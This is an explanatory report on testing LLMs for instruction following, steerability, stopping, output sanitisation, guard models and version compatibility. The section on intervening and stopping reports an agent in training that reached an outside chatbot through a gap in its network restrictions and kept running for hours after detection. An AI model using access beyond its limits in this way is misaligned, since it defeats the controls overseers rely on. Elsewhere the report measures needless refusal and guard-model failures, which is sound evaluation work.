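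IFBench has a multi-turn setting in which the user asks for a text, the model replies, and the user then asks for a rewrite that obeys a new instruction. This tests whether the model can correct a text on request, not whether it still follows an instruction given twenty turns earlier.

In a long conversation, the tester also has to work out which instructions still apply. If a user asks for short answers and later says "explain that in detail", the second request might cancel the first or apply only to the next reply. The answer key needs a rule for such cases, or two graders may mark the same reply differently.

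*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, rates conversations as only moderately difficult to grade, because the earlier turns provide useful context. It rates instructions with a logical structure as harder, such as "if the customer is abroad, list the duties, otherwise leave them out". The judge has to work out which parts apply before it can check them.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

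In most products, the company's system prompt should take priority over the user's messages. In a typical conflict, the system prompt might allow replies only in English while the user asks for French. The benchmarks SysBench and IHEval test how well models follow system prompts.

*The Compliance Gap* cites a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues that tested six models on six types of conflicting instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the primary instruction in 20.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 47.0%. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave.

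A figure like 20.3% is also hard to interpret alone, because a model can fail to obey the primary instruction in several ways. It might obey the user, mix the two instructions, or be unable to follow the primary one even without a conflict. Testers can separate these cases by also giving each instruction on its own. Suppose a model writes entirely in lower case 80% of the time when only the system prompt asks for it, and 60% of the time when the user also asks for capitals. The conflict then accounts for 20 points of the 40% failure rate, and the other 20 points occur even without it.

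The right answer isn't always obvious either. "Keep replies under 100 words" could be a firm limit, perhaps because the replies go out as text messages, or a default that the company would drop for a customer who wants more detail. In the second case, a test that always marks the longer reply wrong would reward an unhelpful assistant. The company has to say which of its instructions users may change.

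### Steerability: changing one thing without changing others

Many instructions ask for a change of degree, such as making a text more formal. A pass-or-fail check is too coarse for these, because the model may change the text too little or too much, or alter something the user wanted to keep. Steerability tests measure both the requested change and any unwanted changes to other qualities.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, had models rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot synopses. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so errors by a model judge can't affect the scores. Each request asked for changes to three of these four qualities, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The main test had 64 texts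 with 32 requests each, or 2,048 requests in total.

The researchers treat the scores as coordinates and calculate three measures:

- **Steering error** is the distance between the result and the goal.
- **Error in the requested direction** is how far the model overshot or fell short, divided by the distance it should have moved the text. (The paper calls this "miscalibration", but it has nothing to do with confidence.)
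- **Side effects** are movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total distance the text moved.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model's version has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. It fell short by 0.1 on difficulty and moved formality by 0.4, so

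$$\text{steering error} = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.41$$

The error in the requested direction is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The text moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a total distance of 0.5, so the side effects are 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This result would look fairly good if the test measured only reading difficulty.

Such results were common. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the scores at random. Its median side-effect score of 0.718 was the best in the Llama 3 family. At that level, a text moves about as far in unwanted directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. The median error in the requested direction fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version, but side effects barely improved.

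Part of the reason seems to be that models associate some qualities with each other. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 tended to make it more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. Users who want an unusual combination, such as a difficult but chatty text, are likely to get worse results.

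The researchers' attempts to improve the results suggest that the errors are only partly due to crude formulas and combinations of scores that may be nearly impossible to write. Taking the best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B gave a median steering error of 0.404, lower than any model they tested achieved with a single attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. So better rewrites were possible, but the model rarely produced them. The side effects remained severe when the researchers changed the prompt, even when they told the model not to change anything else.

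Training helped more. In a simpler test covering only difficulty and formality, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with steering error as a penalty, and the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Average side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. But the untrained model had returned 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which causes no side effects, and the trained model stopped doing this. A model can therefore score well on side effects by leaving texts unchanged, just as a model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero.

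The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Moving a classifier's threshold also has side effects, but the team can measure them on a test set. An LLM's users can word a request in an unlimited number of ways and may not notice what else it changes.

### Limits built into the software

A team can avoid some of these problems by giving the model fewer choices. In a bounded design, ordinary code sets the order of the steps and the model handles the parts that need language. For example, the shop's software could look up an order, have the model classify the complaint, check the refund limit and then have the model write the reply. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed preferred this kind of design.

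Enforcing a limit in the tool makes testing easier, because the limit no longer depends on the model. To test a $50 refund limit, a programmer sends the refund tool a request for $51 and checks that the tool rejects it. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, the tester needs many conversations, including some with persistent customers, and can still only estimate the failure rate. The drawback of enforcing the limit in the tool is that the assistant can't handle a case that nobody planned for.

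The order of steps also matters when the model chooses its own steps. *The Compliance Gap* uses the example of telling an agent to read each file individually. The agent's final report may look the same whether it read every file or only a few, so a program that checks only the report can't detect a violation. The tester needs a record of what the agent did, such as a log of the files it opened, and the software around the model has to keep that record.

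### Intervening and stopping

International standards use "controllability" mainly to mean the ability to intervene. ISO/IEC 25059 defines user controllability as the degree to which a user can intervene in an AI system's functioning appropriately and in time. A related property, "intervenability", concerns an operator's ability to step in to prevent harm. arc42 lists user controllability under interaction capability and intervenability under security. In the shop, user controllability lets a customer cancel a refund request, and intervenability lets an engineer shut down an assistant that is leaking addresses.

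ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), a separate technical specification on controllability, requires a controllable system to show its state to the person or program in control, and to accept and carry out their instructions. A system with a stop button but no display fails the first requirement, because nobody can tell when to press the button.

The specification also assumes that control of an AI system comes from outside it, and that the system and whatever controls it together form a larger system. On this view, a trained model isn't controllable until somebody builds a way to control it. This may explain why Lewis and colleagues left out user controllability and intervenability, even though ISO/IEC 25059 was one of their starting points. They kept only attributes that someone could test on the model alone.

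Testers can still run some tests of intervention on the model. They can give it a simulated task, send a message after the fifth step telling it to stop, and count how many more actions it attempts. They can test corrections the same way, for example by changing the delivery address halfway through an order. But these are tests of instruction following, because the model has to read the message and act on it.

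A person who needs to stop a faulty system can't rely on the model to follow instructions, so the other tests involve the whole system. They check how long a halt takes, whether queued emails are still sent, and what happens if the control system itself fails. Testers should also check what damage the halt causes. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, a sudden halt could leave some records in both and others in neither. TS 8200 counts such effects as part of the cost of control.

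OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out the company's safeguards from training to release, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops models in its research computing. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and output also stops if the system itself goes down. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the halt takes place in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay comes from temporarily stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

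An agent that takes one action per second can take 35 more during a 35-second halt. Those 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to decide to stop the job, which can be much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. The same outlet reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. In a case like this, an instant halt would make almost no difference, so a test of the whole process should also time detection and the decision to stop.

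The 35-second figure also applies only to OpenAI's research jobs. It depends on the company's infrastructure, so the same model on another company's servers could take longer to stop, or have no central stop.

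## Output sanitisation: making output safe to pass on

Output sanitisation means checking, cleaning or blocking a model's output before a person or program receives it. This matters because halting a model doesn't undo what it has already sent. If the shop's assistant emails one customer's address to another, the second customer still has the address even if an engineer shuts the assistant down a minute later.

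A spam filter rarely needs output sanitisation, because its output is one of two labels and a programmer can check in advance that the mail program handles both. A classifier's label may be wrong, and some labels are sensitive in themselves, such as a prediction that someone has an illness. But an LLM's output, unlike a label from a fixed list, can contain a stranger's phone number or a command to delete files, even if nobody who built the product anticipated this.

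### Unsuitable content and unsafe code

Output shouldn't reach a reader if it contains, for example, personal data, passwords, abuse or instructions for causing serious harm. Output can also be harmless to read but dangerous when a program displays or executes it.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, covers both dangers in its 2025 list of the ten main risks in LLM applications. *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* deals with the private part of unsuitable content, including health records, login details and business secrets. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* deals with output that an application passes to other software without enough checking. Users can influence what a model writes, so such an application gives them indirect access to that software's functions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reports that the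 list is in order of criticality, with disclosure second and output handling fifth. The order for a particular product depends on where its output goes.

| Where the output goes | What can go wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser runs code in the reply | Encode the text so that the browser only displays it |
| Database query | Text meant as a value changes the query | Send the value separately from the query |
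| Command line | The computer runs a command nobody approved | Accept only commands from a fixed list |
| File path | The program opens a file outside the intended folder | Check the path against the permitted folder |
| Email template | The message carries code or helps a fraudster | Encode the text before inserting it |

Whether output is safe depends on where it is sent. The apostrophe in the surname O'Brien is just punctuation in a letter, but in a database query it can mark the end of a piece of text. A program that pastes the name into the query may therefore cause an error or run a different query. A parameterised query avoids this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name only as data.

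This remedy doesn't help when the LLM writes the whole query. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table in the database. The query is well formed and contains no personal data, so neither escaping nor a privacy filter would stop it. It is safer to give the model a database account that can read but not delete, which is a bounded design like the shop's $50 refund limit.

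### A pipeline and its tests

Suppose the shop puts four checks between its assistant and the customer. The team tests them by planting examples whose correct treatment it already knows.

| Step | Planted example | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | A refund request with no order number | The check accepts it, or rejects a complete request |
| Escaping or encoding | A reply that contains web page code | The browser runs the code |
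| Detection of personal data | An invented customer's phone number | The number stays in, or the detector removes an order number |
| Guard model | Replies that people have labelled harmful or acceptable | A harmful reply passes, or an acceptable one doesn't |

After these checks, the application releases the reply, redacts part of it or blocks it. The team also needs to test the whole sequence, because the steps can interfere with each other. Escaping may replace the apostrophe in "O'Brien" with a code, and a detector that runs afterwards may no longer recognise the name, so it is often better to escape text last, just before display. Redaction can also remove a field that the format check requires.

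Format checks and escaping follow fixed rules, so a programmer can test them like any other software. Detecting personal data or harmful content takes judgement, so the tester counts the detector's true and false positives and weighs precision against recall, as with any other classifier.

### Finding personal data

Testers usually plant invented data, so that a failed test doesn't expose a real person. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), for example, uses eleven types of mock personal data and groups them by risk, with names and job titles in a lower-risk group than dates of birth and phone numbers.

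*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Its most sensitive category includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1, all personal data | Recall, most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
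| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines fixed patterns with software for recognising names, missed 93% of the most sensitive data. Even the best detector missed 23%. The exact figures deserve some caution, because sensitivity was the label human checkers agreed on least (a kappa of 0.25).

On other material, Presidio removes too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports a recall of 0.747 but a precision of 0.254, so about three in four of the passages it flagged weren't personal data. It often mistook mathematical notation for identifying numbers, and removing those numbers makes a maths lesson much less useful. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measures this damage directly, reporting how many harmless business terms remain as well as the share of personal data caught.

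People sometimes disagree about what to remove. A phone number may be harmless in a public directory but private in a medical record. For *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), researchers labelled 200 documents and had 85 people redact text from them. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for text that must always be removed and 94.1% of those for safe text, but only 47.7% of those for text whose sensitivity depends on context. A better detector can't resolve these disagreements, so a team has to write its own rule before it can count errors.

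### Leaks that don't repeat the exact words

Another kind of test puts a private fact in the model's input and checks whether the output reveals it. Searching the output for the exact words misses many disclosures. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) gives the example of a person from San Francisco whose location a model may disclose only at the level of the country. "Based in the United States" is acceptable, but "from California" is a violation even though it doesn't name the city.

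One study arranges places, ages, ethnicities and occupations in hierarchies, from general to specific. A model judge identifies the most specific level a reader could infer from the output, and a fixed rule compares this with the permitted level. The judge also counts indirect clues, such as 45 years of work experience as a sign of old age. In tests of eleven LLMs on 16,105 samples, 62% of the violations revealed something less specific than the original fact, which a filter looking only for the original words would have missed.

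In workplace tests, an assistant also has to share some of what it knows. *CI-Work* (2026) typically gives a model four sensitive and four essential pieces of information for each task. Across nine LLMs, the violation rate ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. The test also measures how well models convey information.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) used 265 scenarios to test agents that several colleagues share. The agents were more likely to pass on inappropriate information if it looked relevant to the task. To schedule a meeting, for instance, an agent needs the information that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. A filter that looks for names and numbers would let through a message that mentions the appointment.

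The result also depends on where testers look for leaks. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran teams of agents built on five models from 2024 through the 1,000 scenarios in *AgentLeak*. They searched for planted markers and private fields, and used a model judge to find paraphrases. Private data appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs, but in messages between agents in 68.8%. In 68.9% of runs, it appeared in the final output, the messages or the agents' shared memory.

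El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that checking only final outputs misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is the difference between the 68.9% of runs that had a leak and the 27.2% that had one in the final output, so the check misses about 61% of the runs with a leak. They count an unnecessary internal message as a leak even if no outsider reads it. This definition suits privacy laws that limit internal sharing, but it is a weaker measure of actual harm.

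Testers have to check whole conversations as well as individual messages, because several replies can each comply with the policy but together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes this as "compositional leakage".

### Guard models

A guard model labels inputs or outputs as acceptable or not, and an application uses it as a filter. Many guard models are LLMs with further training, but in this role they are classifiers.

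These guards vary a great deal in quality. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 examples, labelled mainly by a majority vote of three LLMs. On final responses, F1 ranged from 34.7% for the first LlamaGuard to 86.1% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B. About 45% of the responses were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 62%. Four of the 18 scored lower.

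The guards also had to quote the words that justified their verdict. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which again did best, scored only 13.7% on a measure of overlap with the labelled evidence in final responses. An application may be able to use a guard like this to block a reply, but can't rely on it to identify which words to redact.

A guard can also score well despite having learned the wrong thing. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe testing an early version of their reply-checking guard on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It got both right in only 13.9% of pairs, while tossing a coin for each reply would get 25%. The guard was mostly judging the prompt. Nearly 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so training did little to make it use the rest of the reply.

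The researchers then trained the guard on matched pairs and on replies that become harmful partway through. Its average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. They excluded copies of the test items from the new training data, but had designed that data partly around the guard's errors on the same benchmarks, so the improvement on new material is probably smaller.

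Of 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of the guard, 19.4% were attributed to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy. Some of a guard's apparent mistakes therefore come from the test, as with automatic answer checkers.

HaloGuard scores each token as the model writes it, so an application can stop a reply before it is complete. But the guard may act too late, after the user has seen the harmful part. The benchmark scores don't measure this error, because they count a harmful reply as caught wherever the guard stops it.

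### One harmful output in a thousand

Benchmarks contain far more harmful text than most products produce. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 outputs:

| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 |
| Acceptable | 999 | 98,901 |

The share of blocked outputs that are harmful is

$$\frac{95}{95+999} \approx 0.087$$

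or about 9%. The other 91% are false alarms, even though the filter is wrong about only 1% of acceptable outputs. To make half of the blocked outputs harmful, the team would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to just under 0.1%.

The filter is still useful because it reduces the share of harmful outputs from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. It also leaves only 1,094 outputs for a slower check by a person or a larger model. If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the outputs that both filters flagged would be harmful. In practice, two filters often make mistakes on the same borderline texts, so the gain would be smaller.

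### Needless refusal

Needless refusal is a failure to help with a harmless request. The assistant itself may refuse, or a guard may block the request or the reply. Users see much the same result either way, but the remedy differs, so testers should measure needless refusal both in the assistant with its guards turned off and in the whole product.

The usual method is to collect harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a theatre. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its own guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, flagged 9.8% of prompts from one such collection, PHTest, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. These prompts are deliberately misleading, so the rates should be much lower in ordinary use. The rates also don't measure how often an assistant would refuse without a guard.

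A guard can raise fewer false alarms by labelling everything on a difficult subject as safe. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard had started to label whole topics as safe. A test of needless refusal therefore needs harmful examples on the same subjects as the harmless ones.

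A team can work out a blocking threshold from how much worse a leak is than a false block. Suppose one released harmful output is as bad as $C$ false blocks. If an output has a probability $p$ of being harmful, blocking it does less expected damage than releasing it when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+C}$$

If a leak is 50 times as bad as a false block, the team should block any output with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful. The filter that was right about only 9% of its blocks is then worth using, because it makes 999 false blocks but prevents 95 leaks, which would be as bad as 4,750 false blocks. If a leak is only five times as bad, the same filter does more harm than good.

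### Whether a guard's confidence can be trusted

A rule like "block above 2%" works only if the guard's probabilities are accurate. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Those guards are now old, but newer results suggest that guards' confidence scores can still cause problems.

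Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared eight models on 4,338 responses, 1,040 of them harmful. They measured each model at its default setting, then chose thresholds that flagged at most 5% or 10% of safe responses. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | F1, default | Safe responses flagged, default | Harmful caught, 5% limit | Harmful caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
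| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.3% | 11.0% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.3% | 12.8% | 31.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 73.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 71.0% | 4.5% | 65.7% | 76.3% |

GLM and DeepSeek have higher F1 scores than Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral but catch fewer harmful responses at the 5% limit. GLM and DeepSeek are general-purpose models that reason before classifying a response, and their scores cluster near 0 or 1. Many safe responses therefore score almost as high as harmful ones, so a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through much of the harmful material. Temperature scaling wouldn't fix this, because it changes the scores but not their order.

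Iris Content Guard's large lead calls for some caution because Ovalle and colleagues built both the guard and the test, and trained the guard on the policy that the test uses. Most of the other models only received that policy in a prompt, and Qwen3Guard used its own.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate of harmful responses. At its default setting, Iris Content Guard wrongly flagged 191 safe responses and, judging by its F1 score, caught about 987 harmful ones, so about 84% of its flags were correct. If only one response in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because the test includes many borderline cases that are rare in everyday conversations. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

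### The model or the system around it

Output sanitisation is mainly a property of the system. The same reply may be safe in a text message and unsafe on a web page, so testing the model alone is not enough to tell whether the reply is safe. The Software Engineering Institute's quality model leaves out system properties. However, Lewis and colleagues define a component broadly, as the trained model with its data pipeline and, optionally, software that converts its output into the form other programs need, so a format check or an escaping step could be part of the component.

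The model's own behaviour still matters, because a filter has less to catch if the model rarely writes anything unsuitable. But instructions alone are weak protection. OWASP recommends telling the model in its system prompt which types of data to withhold, but warns that it may not always comply. The wide range of results in workplace tests suggests that some models distinguish public from confidential information better than others, though none does so reliably. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* therefore overstates the problem when it attributes leaks to an LLM's inability to make this distinction.

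A more dependable measure is to withhold information the task doesn't require. A model can't reveal a record it never received, unless it memorised that record in training. Gupta and colleagues found that dividing data among separate agents considerably reduced violations, largely because the agents shared less information overall. The agents also became less useful, so limiting access has the same drawback as filtering.

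A team should therefore measure leaks both before and after filtering. Suppose the assistant reveals private data in 2% of test conversations and the filter catches 90% of these leaks, leaving leaks in 0.2% of conversations. If a new version of the model leaks in 6% of conversations and the same filter still catches 90% of the leaks, the product's leak rate triples to 0.6%.

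## Compatibility with other software and with earlier versions

A new version of a model can cause compatibility problems as well as extra leaks. It might write dates in a format that the shop's order system rejects, or fail at requests that the old version handled well.

ISO/IEC 25010, the general quality model for software, divides compatibility into co-existence, which means that products can share an environment and its resources without harming each other, and interoperability, which means that they can exchange information and use it. Lewis and colleagues point out that co-existence depends on what else is running, so a model's developer can't evaluate it alone. It can only be tested on the whole system, though it may lead to requirements for the model, such as a limit on its response time.

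A team can test an LLM for two kinds of compatibility: whether its output fits other software, and whether a new version works in a product built around an earlier one.

### Output that another program can read

Unlike a classifier's label, an LLM's output can take any form, so the model has to use the format the receiving program expects. This is often JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and a schema specifies the required fields and the type of value each one holds. Tool calls work in much the same way, with the model naming a tool and filling in its arguments.

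Suppose the shop's refund tool needs an order number and an amount, both as numbers, and a customer wants 20 dollars back for order 4471.

| Model's output | Valid JSON? | Matches the schema? | Right content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Sure! {"order": 4471, "amount": 20}` | No | No | Yes |
| `{"order": 4471, "amount": "20 dollars"}` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `{"order": 4417, "amount": 20}` | Yes | Yes | No |
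| `{"order": 4471, "amount": 20}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Constrained decoding prevents the first two outputs. Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would make the output invalid to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose that after `"amount":` the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a quotation mark, 0.2 to "20" and 0.1 to "25". The schema requires a number, so the software removes the quotation mark, and the probability of "20" rises to 0.67 and that of "25" to 0.33. The output will have the right form, but there is still a one-in-three chance that it gives the wrong amount, 25.

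Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. The models' output matched the schema on 11 to 14 tasks without constraints and on all 14 with them. Some of the content improved too. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, but gave the right numbers when the software forced them to write numbers.

Other errors remained. One task required tool calls for a web search and an email, but the smallest model wrote only the search call. The schema accepted a single call, so this output was valid. Another model made both calls but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email. This output got full marks because the scoring checked only that the arguments were present.

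Enforcing a format can also make answers worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason is that a schema can rule out the answer a model would otherwise give. If a refund form accepts only "damaged" or "late" as a reason and the customer gave neither, the model has to pick a false one. Adding "unknown" to the schema would avoid this.

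According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the JSON schema language. None of the outputs for company filings with a large schema (369 fields) was valid, with or without these modes.

### Valid form, wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured form and content separately. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the answer with a reference. The table shows the results for four of the models on the 5,000 questions about ordinary written text.

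| Model | Answers that match the schema | Values that match the reference | Answers that match completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

Strict scoring accounts for part of the large gap between the first two columns. A model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American" gets no credit. In the researchers' own example, one of the six values is a free-text explanation, which a model is very unlikely to match word for word, so an otherwise perfect answer would score five out of six, or 83%. On meeting transcripts, the best model matched only 23.7% of values exactly but scored 46.4% on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

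Schema enforcement made little difference to the content. In a test of three models on the transcripts, it changed the share of matching values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting validity and correctness as separate metrics.

Tool-calling scores also depend on the format of the calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A task counted as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.6 points higher when it wrote its calls as program code instead of JSON. But on tasks that needed several calls at once, code lowered the average score of the 14 models by 14.1 points.

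A model may score very low only because its output isn't in the expected format. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), GPT-5.4 got 5.7% of calls exactly right on an adapted version of the same leaderboard, because it wrote calls that the checker couldn't parse. With three examples in the prompt, it got 61.6% right.

### Negative flips

An upgrade can make some answers worse even when it improves the average. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Researchers first studied the problem in classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate for image classifiers.

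Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, and 4% of cases flip from right to wrong. Then 9% must flip from wrong to right, since the net gain is 5 percentage points.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 76% | 4% |
| Old model wrong | 9% | 11% |

The two accuracy figures alone would allow a negative flip rate anywhere from 0% to 15%, since the new model gets 15% of cases wrong. The rate also depends on the denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all cases, which gives 4% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 4/80, or 5%.

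LLMs make flips harder to count because their answers vary between runs. If both versions answer a question correctly 60% of the time, comparing one run of each will show a negative flip with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, although accuracy on that question has not changed.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as improved or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels to check for false alarms, this rule produced almost none.

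| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions improved | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instruction following | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
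| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instruction following | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade improved the answers to some questions and worsened the answers to others. The shares of answers that improved or worsened would probably be lower in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither close to perfect nor very low.

The 3.9-point fall in the last row also depends on the scoring. It shrinks to 0.04 points under loose scoring, which ignores small differences in format, so nearly all of the decline was in exact formatting.

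Comparing a single run of each version was an unreliable way to detect these changes. Across all the comparisons, including the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, 202 results were reliably worse, but single runs showed a negative flip in only 87 of them (43%). Single runs also showed 88 other negative flips, most of them on questions with no clear change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar problem with small open models, where single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

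### Prompts and workflows built on an older model

Product teams notice these changes because they have fitted their prompts, tests and other software to one model's behaviour. Pan and colleagues report that a newer model can break an agent's workflow, so some teams keep old models running alongside new ones. They cite only one of the 20 teams they interviewed as an example, so it is unclear how common this practice is. Interviewees also said that teams that train a model further on their own data have to repeat that training when the version changes.

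A team that runs both models must decide which requests to send to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried sending it the 10% of requests that looked most likely to flip. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Gains were limited because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. No single warning sign worked best across tasks and upgrades.

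The evidence on moving prompts between models is mixed. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a business search product that turns questions into database operations. Its prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and left out sorting, and GPT-4.5-preview added messages that the product couldn't parse. A small failure rate can matter here because each search makes 33 model calls on average. Rewriting the prompts raised the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%.

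In other studies, prompts transferred fairly well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts optimised for one model to others in a group of 11, and accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower than with the receiving model's ordinary prompt. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on other models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better one. These results suggest that a team should test the old prompt before spending time on a new one.

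### When the old model disappears

A team that rents an LLM loses access when the provider retires it, whereas a team that trains its own classifier can keep using it indefinitely. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved software away from retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Human coders classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs and most of the others as planned changes or tidying up, so a late change doesn't necessarily mean the application had broken.

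Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of the changes were late, compared with 13% for a service for which OpenAI gave a year's notice. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, which may have encouraged people to plan.

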